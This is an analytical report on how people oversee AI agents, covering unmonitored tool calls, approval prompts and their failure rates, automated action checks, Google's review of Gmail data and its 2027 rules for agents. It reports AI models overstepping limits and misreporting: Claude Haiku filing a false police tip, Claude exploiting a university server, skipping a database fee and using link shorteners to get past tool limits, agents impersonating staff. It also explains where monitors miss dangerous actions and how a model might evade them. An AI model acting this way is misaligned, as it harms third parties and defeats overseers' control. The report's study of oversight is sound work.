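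In the API sample, 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way, which leaves roughly 270,000 with no sign of one. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The percentages alone don't show how many of the irreversible calls also had no sign of a person.

The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was. For instance, an agent may be moderating a message that a person wrote, with nobody steering the agent. A person can also be involved in a task without looking at the particular action. But some customers may review their agents' work afterwards, which Anthropic can't see, so the remaining 27% is only a rough guide to how much goes unmonitored.

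People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude found a person involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex. If complex tasks do more damage when they go wrong, people should be more involved in them, but approving every step becomes unbearable when there are 400 steps rather than four.

Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so we can learn little from the averages about assistants that handle mail. Two groups of calls are closer to the architect's work. In one, agents sent meeting reminders, and in the other they watched an inbox and alerted someone to urgent messages. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated both groups above 7 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk. The risk score may be too low for the second group, because reading emails from strangers exposes an agent to prompt injection.

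New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the point where it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when they need to, and it argues against laws that would make people approve every action.

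That may be right for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. But for the other 91% of turns, the data don't show whether the user was watching closely. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then shortened somewhat.

The figures on approval are already out of date. In February, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic has since made Auto mode the default, so new users now start with an automated check of actions. Fewer people now have the chance to catch errors by approving each action, whether or not they caught many before.

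### Why checking falls behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer a general explanation for this trend in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing gets cheaper and models improve. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because checking takes a person's time and often experience in the field. They argue that the first popular uses of AI were chat, pictures and short pieces of code partly because a person can judge those in seconds, which isn't possible for longer tasks with higher stakes.

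The numbers involved could become very large. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, at the upper bound. Suppose that agents around the world take five billion actions a day, which would be only two or three each, and that 10,000 people do nothing but review them, reading 200 a day:

share reviewed = (10,000 × 200) / 5,000,000,000 = 0.04%

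The reviewers would see one action in 2,500, and reading every action would take 25 million people. They could do better by focusing on actions that nobody can undo. If those made up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample, there would be 40 million a day, and the same reviewers could read 5% of them. But a machine would first have to pick out those 40 million correctly, because the total would be too large for people to sort.

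Users could also check their own assistants' work, and they far outnumber the reviewers developers employ. But checking often isn't worth the effort for an individual user.

The architect's practice has an assistant that answers clients who want to reschedule. Reading each reply before it goes out takes a minute of an employee's time, worth 50 cents. If one reply in 200 contains a mistake that costs the practice $60 and its clients $140, an employee who caught every mistake would prevent an average of $1 of harm per reply. Only 30 cents of that would be the practice's own loss, so it saves money by not checking. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to make this choice and recommend liability rules that would make firms bear more of the harm.

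Cheaper AI makes this worse by adding jobs too small to be worth checking. A meeting reminder that saves the practice 20 cents is worth sending if the assistant can do it for one cent, but not if reading it first takes 50 cents of someone's time. As prices fall, people will give assistants more of these small jobs, and the unmonitored share will rise even if people still check everything they did before.

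Catalini and colleagues also worry about where future checkers will come from. People learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work early in their careers, and firms automate that work first. The practice that didn't replace its office manager lost the person most likely to notice that the assistant had moved the wrong meeting.

This is a theoretical model, and it probably overstates how much checking people must do. A simple program can confirm that the time in an email matches the time in the calendar. The tests of Codex showed that automated action checks also do some good. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad actions will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. Users have no way of finding out how much the mistakes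 overlap.

### Google's reviewers and private mail

More human review also means that more strangers read private messages. In October 2023 Google promised that human reviewers would not see people's Gmail, Docs or Drive content when they connected it to Bard, the assistant now called Gemini. The promise is still online, but the German blog post *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* (2026) points out that Google added a note in brackets beneath it on 16 October 2026. According to the note, data from connected apps "can also be subject to human review in limited circumstances".

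Google confirms on its help page that people review data from connected apps. The German post quotes a more detailed passage from that page, which limits the review to "a subset" of the data and includes outside contractors among the reviewers. *Connecting Google Gemini to Google Workspace* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) includes Claude's check of Google's documentation. According to that check, Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, and people still review some chats for safety after a user switches off the activity setting.

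Users may not know which emails they are exposing. O'Shei (2026), in *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review*, writes that a casual question can make Gemini search a connected mailbox even if the user never mentions Gmail, and that Gemini may then pull in a whole email. O'Shei relies on an anonymous GitHub post without screenshots or logs, so this account of what triggers a search is weaker evidence than Google's own statements about review.

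Google's terms are different for companies. O'Shei and Hetzscholdt both report that its business contracts rule out human review of customers' content and training on it, and Hetzscholdt adds that a customer can permit either. Google confirms on its help page for personal accounts that people review consumer data, but the evidence for the business exclusion is these two descriptions of the contracts.

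Reviewing consumer data seems to reduce privacy more than it improves oversight. If Maya had planned her weekend away with Gemini, a contractor might have read Daniel's diagnosis. The contractor could judge whether the email was relevant to her question, but wouldn't know whether the hotel suited her or whether Daniel minded. The contractor also couldn't have stopped anything, because the review comes afterwards. The review could still help Google find a general fault, such as Gemini pulling up medical emails when people ask about restaurants.

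A business that pays to be exempt from this review is left to check its assistants' work itself. A bank can have its own staff read the records. The architect's practice gets the same privacy on a business plan, but it may have nobody with the time to read them.

### Monitoring that reports only totals

Developers can learn something from private conversations without people reading them. For its February study, Anthropic had Claude classify the tool calls and sort similar ones into groups. The researchers then worked with a description and average scores for each group. They left out any group with too few calls or customers. Anthropic says privacy constraints kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

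This works well for questions about trends, such as whether agents are moving from coding into finance. It is much worse at finding rare harms. Suppose a planted email has made assistants at 12 firms forward their contracts to a thief. If the software drops any group with fewer than 20 customers, this group would never appear in the results. If the software instead filed those calls under "send documents to clients", they would be hidden among thousands of harmless emails. Even if the group did appear, nobody could tell from the results which firms to warn.

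A developer could add a second system that flags suspicious conversations and let its staff open only those. Daniel's email would stay private unless the system flagged the conversation containing it. But if the system wrongly flagged one action in 1,000, five billion actions a day would produce five million false alarms, and the 10,000 reviewers can read only two million actions a day. The developer would have to flag fewer actions, and so miss more of the suspicious ones, or have another model sort through the alarms.

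### The false police tip

A developer can take months to notice what its model did, even when it has a complete record and is free to read it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases from the company's own tests.

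Claude was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about a real killing and had a form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

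The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Until then, neither the company nor the police knew about it. Anthropic made the case public on 9 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

In other cases, Claude exploited a flaw in a university's server, searched a state agency's database without paying the fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the government agencies involved and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal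 tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the number of transcripts it reviewed. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out how often Claude behaves this way.

Even a large search of transcripts can miss incidents. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and it reported three. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Those transcripts included a fourth break-in, from January.

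The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Software first looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. One person reviewing 200 of these a day would have needed 46,000 working days, or about two centuries. The search found all four known break-ins again and no others as serious. This counts in favour of automated review, but finding known cases is a weaker test than finding new ones, and Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models.

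These were tests, and a user waiting for an answer might have noticed something sooner. But nobody was waiting for the false tip, just as nobody waits for a reply the architect's assistant sends at midnight. Anthropic could also read its own transcripts without intruding on anyone, which it can't do with customers' mail.

The people affected by an incident are sometimes better placed to report it. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving Trajectory Labs, the company that compared Claude Code with Codex. During an evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but did not access any private data. An AI research group is more likely to investigate such an incident than a police department that filters its email for spam.

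### What developers disclose

Buyers and regulators who want to know how closely a developer monitors its agents mostly have to rely on what it publishes. For their index, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each of 30 agents, including ChatGPT's agent, Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. As of the end of 2025, they found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items.

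Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor their usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers couldn't tell whether a customer could follow an individual task. Ten agents showed a detailed record of their actions, and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them.

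A company with missing information may still have tested or monitored its agent. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents themselves, and they gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The amount of public information also varied by agent, from all eight safety items for Claude Code to one each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot. The index is too old to cover Muse.

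Commercial incentives probably explain part of why developers often don't publish safety results. Nine of the agents had published performance scores, which help sell a product, but the researchers note that safety results were often missing for those same agents. A developer that publishes its failures gives customers a reason to hesitate, which a rival can avoid by publishing nothing.

People often don't know when they are dealing with someone else's assistant. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI. Six identified themselves to websites in a way that resembles an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT's agent digitally signed its web requests, which lets a site confirm where they came from. A client who gets an odd reply from the architect at midnight may therefore assume the architect was tired and never mention it, so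 the firm may never learn of the mistake.

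## Can people oversee assistants by approving their actions?

Approval prompts matter a lot if nobody is likely to notice a mistake afterwards. Most of the evidence on how well people answer these prompts comes from coding assistants, which show them far more often than an assistant that reschedules meetings.

### How people answer prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports an approval rate of 97.1% over one week for Kiro, Amazon's coding tool.

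Many users may well approve requests without reading them, as Anthropic suspects, but a high approval rate can't show this. Nearly everything a coding assistant asks to do is harmless, so a user who studied every request would also approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated action check, which doesn't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Careful reviewers differ from careless ones in how they respond to the rare bad request.

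The same users are much more willing to reject a plan. When Claude Code sets out what it intends to do and asks for approval, they reject 39% of the plans. Some of those rejections may only be requests for a better plan, so the figure doesn't show how many plans are dangerous. But a plan is written in ordinary language and concerns something the user has an opinion about, while a prompt to approve an action may show a line of code that means nothing to them.

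A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off, as do 13.4% of Kiro's. Some users keep the prompts on but write rules that exempt certain commands. A rule allowing any command that begins with "python" is broader than it sounds, because Python is a programming language and the assistant can use it to run almost any program. Trębacz and colleagues found this rule among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI. One person had given OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, standing permission to launch another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

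Developers who carefully check the code their agents write don't seem to take the same care when approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents were most relaxed about actions that used the internet, outside services or connected tools, which is the type that matters most for connected accounts. 36% often approved these without close review, compared with 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

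Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The figures come from volunteers' reports of their own habits, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

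### The experiment with planted commands

To test how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic then tested the automated action check in Claude Code's Auto mode on the same commands.

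The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%) and the check blocked it 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reported that the check alone caught it 800 times and the testers alone caught it six times. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

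A person alone stops 143 dangerous commands, the check alone stops 937 (89.0%), and the two together stop 943 (89.6%). Adding a person to the check therefore stops six more commands, and about one dangerous command in ten still gets past both.

A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses. If the testers and the check had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they refused only six. People seem to have done worst on the commands that the check missed, perhaps because some commands look harmless to any reviewer. However, if Anthropic used only a few different commands, a single confusing one could account for much of this result.

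The result applies to people who review as these testers did. Someone who caught half of the 116 would cut the combined misses to 58, a worthwhile improvement. But asking that person to approve every action, including the thousands that are fine, would probably lead them to review as the testers did.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers call this decline approval fatigue. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. They may not have understood what the commands did or may not have expected any danger, and breaks would not fix either problem.

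The rate for ordinary users may differ from 13.6%. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose, and many may reasonably have assumed that nothing in it could do any damage. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably look harder, but people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual. The experiment also left out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% despite being useless.

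Anthropic's comparison of real sessions avoids the artificial setting but has a worse problem: it used only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Anthropic took these sessions in May and June 2026 from customers who allow such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode.

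These are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 Auto mode sessions, a million sessions of each kind would include 63 with serious harm under manual approval and 72 in Auto mode, reversing the result. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The experiment is much better evidence than these figures that the check outperforms a typical user.

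### What the automated check misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. Claude could read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check. For riskier actions, a separate model received the user's messages and the action Claude proposed. Anthropic removed Claude's own explanations so that Claude couldn't persuade the model to approve an action.

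The check had two stages. The first gave a fast yes or no and erred towards blocking. The second reasoned more carefully about whatever the first had flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

For someone whose assistant takes 500 harmless actions a day, the second stage reduces false alarms from about 42 to two. It also more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. This trade of safety for convenience is sensible if people who get 42 false alarms a day would turn the check off, but the developer makes it on the user's behalf.

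The 17% comes from 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

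Some of these 52 cases are in the set because an employee refused the action, so people did catch some real dangers in their own work. The check missed some of the 52 cases. Anthropic concedes that Auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company has since strengthened the check but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

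OpenAI's check, Auto-review, works alongside a sandbox, a restricted area where Codex can act freely but can't reach the rest of the computer or the internet. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Without Auto-review, a person would have been asked to approve the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and only the other three reached a person.

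In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers can mislead it, and that a model hiding its intentions might write an innocent-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

### The incentive to remove prompts

Approval prompts interrupt the long tasks that developers most want to sell. Anthropic wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), when it launched the feature in March, that with prompts on, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Trębacz and colleagues make the same complaint about Codex.

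Customers also want the prompts removed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose assistant now compiles daily notes from his code, chat and project software with nobody watching. Among Anthropic's business customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). Teams that adopted auto mode early may have been more productive anyway, so removing the prompts probably doesn't account for the whole 25%.

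Anthropic also cites a customer, Gusto, where the check refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions, as evidence that the check is "doing real work". That may be true, but the figure is weak evidence unless we know how many of the refusals were right. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 40 harmless actions would have about a 15% chance of at least one refusal.

Companies' commercial motive for reducing approval prompts doesn't make the safety argument for doing so wrong. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user who spends ten seconds on each catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones. That user answers about 7,350 prompts, which takes about 20 hours, for each bad action stopped. A user who spent 30 seconds on each and caught 80% would need about ten hours. Careless approval takes more time per danger caught than careful approval does, so companies shouldn't regret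 losing it. The worry is that the same change also removes prompts for people who were reading them.

When Auto mode became Claude Code's default in August, Anthropic also stopped charging users on most of its plans for the extra computing. On 22 October it announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The architect had kept the default settings, so the next email to a client might then go out without an approval prompt.

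Anthropic says it used what it learned from Claude Code to strengthen Auto mode in its other products. But the data it published in August cover only code, and emails are easier for a person to check. An approval prompt for an email shows a name and a few sentences in plain English. The architect can see at once if it's going to the wrong client, while an automated check may lack the information to tell which client the architect meant.

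Anthropic seems to recognise this. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises people to stay close, or consider returning to manual approval, for work involving "money, messages sent as you, important files". Yet automatic approval is the default in the newer version of the browser panel. In every mode of the panel, Anthropic prohibits Claude from buying things, creating accounts or permanently deleting emails.

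Other companies still have people approve actions by default. OpenAI starts users of its desktop app in "Ask for approval", and Auto-review appears in the menu only after they enable it in the settings. According to Hall, an editor at the technology site 9to5Mac, OpenAI at one point withheld automatic approval from its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as a precaution. Amazon's automatic review for Kiro is also off by default, and Amazon charges the customer's plan for each review. Google's Spark, which handles mail and shopping rather than code, is designed to ask first.

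The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than you would expect from the labels, because OpenAI's sandbox already removes most approval prompts. OpenAI has the same reasons as Anthropic to remove the rest. It has been slower to do so, possibly because its check did worse against prompt injection in July.

### Whether supervisors lose their skill

Even a user who reads every approval prompt has to know enough to judge it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents erodes this knowledge ("oversight degrades the overseer"). The paper builds on the work of psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work through which operators keep their skills. Operators then step in only when something unusual happens, which is when they need those skills most.

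Mitchell and colleagues also describe a risk in how models are trained. Developers often train and evaluate models on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make further careless approvals more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it.

Their evidence that skills decline is weaker than their evidence that attention does. They cite research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between regions of the brain, but this doesn't show that people become unable to spot a bad command. They also cite experienced developers who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People can take these shortcuts without having lost any skill.

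In a study by Balepur and colleagues, cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), people with coding agents did better on a first task than people without them, but understood the code less well, even though they were supposed to be responsible for it. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. They don't seem to have ended up worse programmers than the others. The architect's practice could similarly end up knowing less about its dealings with clients if nobody there reads the correspondence.

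The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment isn't evidence of lost skill either, because it happened within a single session. It may reflect tiredness, which people recover from with rest, without the practice they would need to regain a lost skill. A better test of the theory would follow supervisors for a year, have some of them regularly work unaided, and give both groups planted mistakes to find.

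It's also unclear how much skill a supervisor can lose and still catch an assistant's mistakes. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), with Claude rating how well each user knew the subject. Novices' sessions ended in confirmed success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone from intermediate upwards, so a working knowledge brought most of the benefit. If the same is true of spotting mistakes, which Anthropic didn't measure, an expert could lose a fair amount of skill and still be a useful supervisor, and beginners who never learned the job would be the bigger problem.

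*The End of Code Review* (2026) disagrees with Mitchell and colleagues, arguing that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, faster and at a larger scale. It would keep people for high-stakes decisions, such as changes to the security of regulated systems. That is a reasonable use of scarce attention, but it raises Bainbridge's problem, because the hardest judgements would fall to people who haven't reviewed ordinary code for years.

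Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. This difference may make it harder to adapt, but it doesn't show that people won't.

As practical remedies, they suggest that supervisors write down their own decisions before seeing the agent's. An employer could schedule breaks, have staff do some of the work without AI, and make sure the person approving an action doesn't benefit from approving it. It could also plant errors to see whether anyone catches them, as Anthropic did with its testers.

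Suppose the architect's practice has an employee approve the assistant's replies to clients, and tests the employee by adding five clearly wrong replies that software will block from being sent. An employee who normally catches 80% of mistakes would almost never miss all five, while one as inattentive as the testers would do so nearly half the time. Missing all five would therefore be a strong reason to change the arrangement, though catching one or two would be less conclusive.

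Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. That dislike is a serious problem for a developer, because its rivals are removing the friction that these designs would add. Employers can introduce breaks and practice without the developer's help, but a household has nobody to do this.

### Approving plans, limiting permissions and checking samples

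In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, a division that plan approval fits well. A typical session had about four instructions from the user, each followed by around ten actions, so approving a plan for each instruction would mean four decisions instead of as many as 40. Plan approval also addresses the most common problem. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

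A plan can't cover what the assistant discovers later. The architect might approve "move Thursday's client meeting and email the client" without realising that the assistant had picked the wrong client. If the plan named the client, the architect would probably notice the mistake. But approving the plan wouldn't guard against an instruction planted in the client's last email, because the assistant would open that email only after the approval.

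A plan keeps a person in charge only if the software holds the assistant to it. The older version of the Claude in Chrome panel partly did this. Its plans listed the websites Claude would use, and Claude had to ask again before visiting any others. In the newer version, Claude may ask a question or two but offers no plan for approval. Given how often Claude Code users reject plans, Anthropic may have removed the form of approval that people take most seriously.

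Limits on what an assistant can do, such as OpenAI's sandbox, work even when nobody is paying attention. They are harder to set for email, because sending a message can be either useful or harmful. Google's permission scope can't restrict an assistant to replying only to the person who wrote. But the assistant's developer could add that rule, forbid attachments, or hold each message for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. In more than half of the answers, they asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo what the agent did.

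Checking a sample of an assistant's replies afterwards can reveal recurring mistakes, although it can't recall an email that has already been sent. If one reply in 200 contains a mistake, a reviewer who reads 20 random replies a week and recognises every mistake has about a 10% chance of finding one in the first week and a 63% chance within ten weeks. If the reviewer recognises only half of the mistakes, the ten-week chance drops to 39%. For a disaster that happens once in 10,000 replies, the ten-week chance is 2% even with a perfect reviewer. Sampling is therefore useful for finding common faults but not rare ones. It also requires records that somebody reads, and only 20% of the surveyed developers logged or audited what their agents did.

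Using all of these methods, the architect would decide what the assistant is for and how much damage it can do, but wouldn't decide on each message. Most people manage a junior colleague this way, though the colleague, unlike the assistant, usually knows when to come and ask.

Amazon's tool tries to reproduce this by having its automated check send the user only the cases it can't decide. In a week of internal use, it sent about six of every 1,000 actions to the user. Before that, in a separate sample of sessions, Kiro had asked users to approve 158 of every 1,000. People may read six prompts more carefully than 158, but Giri and Raina don't report whether they do. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, which suggests that showing fewer prompts won't be enough. The prompt also has to show something the user can judge, such as the client's name and the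 full text of the email.

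## When Google, Amazon and banks restrict outside assistants

A limit on what an assistant can do with email is most dependable when the assistant's developer can't remove it. Google can impose such limits on every outside assistant that connects to Gmail, whatever the developer or user prefers. But Google also sells Gemini, so its rules also bind its competitors. Amazon, the big banks and Salesforce have similarly mixed motives in controlling access to shopping, money and workplace messages, and all have restricted outside software since 2025.

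### Google's November 2026 rules

Until now, AI agents have reached Gmail, Drive and Calendar through the same APIs as any other software. On 24 November 2026, Google announced that from 1 February 2027 agents must use either its own MCP servers or its command-line tool, which is for agents running on a developer's own machines. The rule covers any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent", according to the new contract quoted in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026). Developers may not disguise an agent to avoid the rule. If they break either condition, Google can cut off the tool or suspend the account.

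Google won't close the older APIs to agents altogether. *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (gabrielanhaia, 2026) quotes Google's statement that "technical enforcement begins" in February, but the enforcement Smith describes is a cap on volume. Agents that keep using the older APIs will get only the basic allowance, even if the developer has paid for more, and the developer will be in breach of contract. Ordinary programs, such as a nightly backup, can carry on as before. This distinction is sensible on security grounds, since a backup program will copy a planted instruction without obeying it.

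Billing starts on 1 April. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes the terms from Google's pricing guide. Each developer project gets up to 5,000 free requests a day for each Google app. The paid tier costs $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests, depending on how heavy the request is, with discounts for big spenders. A developer on that tier pays from the first request, not the 5,001st. Before discounts, an assistant making 50 million requests a day would pay:

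50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.10 = $5,000 a day at the lowest rate

50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.50 = $25,000 a day at the highest rate

That comes to between $1.8 million and $9.1 million a year. If each user's assistant made 20 requests a day, this sum would cover 2.5 million users, at 6 to 30 cents each per month. A developer charging $20 a month can easily afford this. Small developers don't face a sudden jump, because one that just outgrew the free tier would pay between 50 cents and $2.50 a day. According to Parekh, Google expects fewer than one in 100 of the developers whose agents now use Workspace to exceed the free allowance. That is a share of developers, not users, and most users probably use a few large assistants.

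Total fees are much higher for an assistant that monitors an inbox. Google's public Gmail server doesn't notify an agent when new mail arrives, so the agent has to keep checking. Checking once a minute would take 43,200 requests a month for each user and cost $4.32 to $21.60, which at the top rate is more than a typical subscription. Privacy campaigners who object to standing access might welcome that cost, but it would make competing with Gemini on urgent messages more expensive for developers.

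### What the rules add to oversight

Google executives Thota and Calder (2026), in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, present the change as a way to build trust and control into a service with 4 billion users. GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に、Googleがメール送信や共有変更に人の確認を挟む仕組みを一般提供* (2026) explains Google's reasoning. In Google's view, a valid digital key used to be good enough evidence that the user wanted whatever the software did, but it no longer is when an agent moves between mail, documents and other systems and decides for itself what to do next.

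Google checks every tool call an agent makes against the organisation's permissions, its rules against data leaks and any confidentiality labels. The agent can draft an email or summarise a document without asking the user, but it needs the user's confirmation before it sends mail, changes who can see a Drive file or edits many items at once.

At present, only Anthropic's software stops Claude from sending the architect's messages without approval. A confirmation enforced by Google could add a second barrier, run by a different company. It might also restore a prompt that Claude's Auto mode would skip, and an email is the kind of action people can judge. The protection is stronger if the prompt appears on Google's own page, where a fault in Claude can't bypass it. If Claude's app shows the prompt and passes the answer back, Google is still relying on Anthropic's software.

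Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) also lists audit logs and administrator controls among the built-in features. Because agents will connect through their own channel, a log could show whether the architect or Claude opened a client's message, which Google's records often can't show now. A client whose contract leaked could then more easily hold the right company responsible. The logs will help households less, because nobody there has the job of reading them.

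The rules on stored data may do more for privacy than the confirmations. Developers may process Workspace data only "to fulfill active, user-authorized tasks", Smith reports, and must delete it when the user disconnects. Google can also limit developers to 30 days for memory indexes, user profiles and similar material built from the data. OpenAI currently keeps memories and chats when a user disconnects an app, so it would probably have to change this for Gmail. If Maya's assistant had saved Daniel's diagnosis as a memory, its developer might have to delete it within a month, even if Daniel never learned that it existed. Under a 30-day limit, however, an assistant that indexes an inbox to answer questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild the index every month or drop it.

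These restrictions are weakest against the people most likely to do harm. Google starts by asking developers to tick a box if their software uses AI, and a developer who intends to steal data won't tick it. Strict rules for connectors also give honest developers a reason to have their assistants use the browser instead. An assistant that clicks through Gmail as a signed-in user makes no MCP requests and may leave no separate record, and its developer pays no fee. If many developers did this, Google would see less of what assistants do than it does today.

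### Tools that most outside developers don't get

Two days after the launch, Smith compared what Google's public servers could do with what Anthropic advertises for Claude.

| Action | Public servers, 26 November 2026 | Claude's connector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search and read mail | Yes | Yes |
| Create a draft | Yes | Yes |
| Send, reply to or forward mail | No | Yes |
| Move a Drive file or put it in the trash | No | Yes |

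Google's documentation said the missing Gmail tools "require partner access and aren't generally available". Google had not said who could become a partner or when everyone else would get the tools. From February, independent developers will only be able to draft emails, even for users who have agreed to let them send mail, unless they break their contracts by using the older API.

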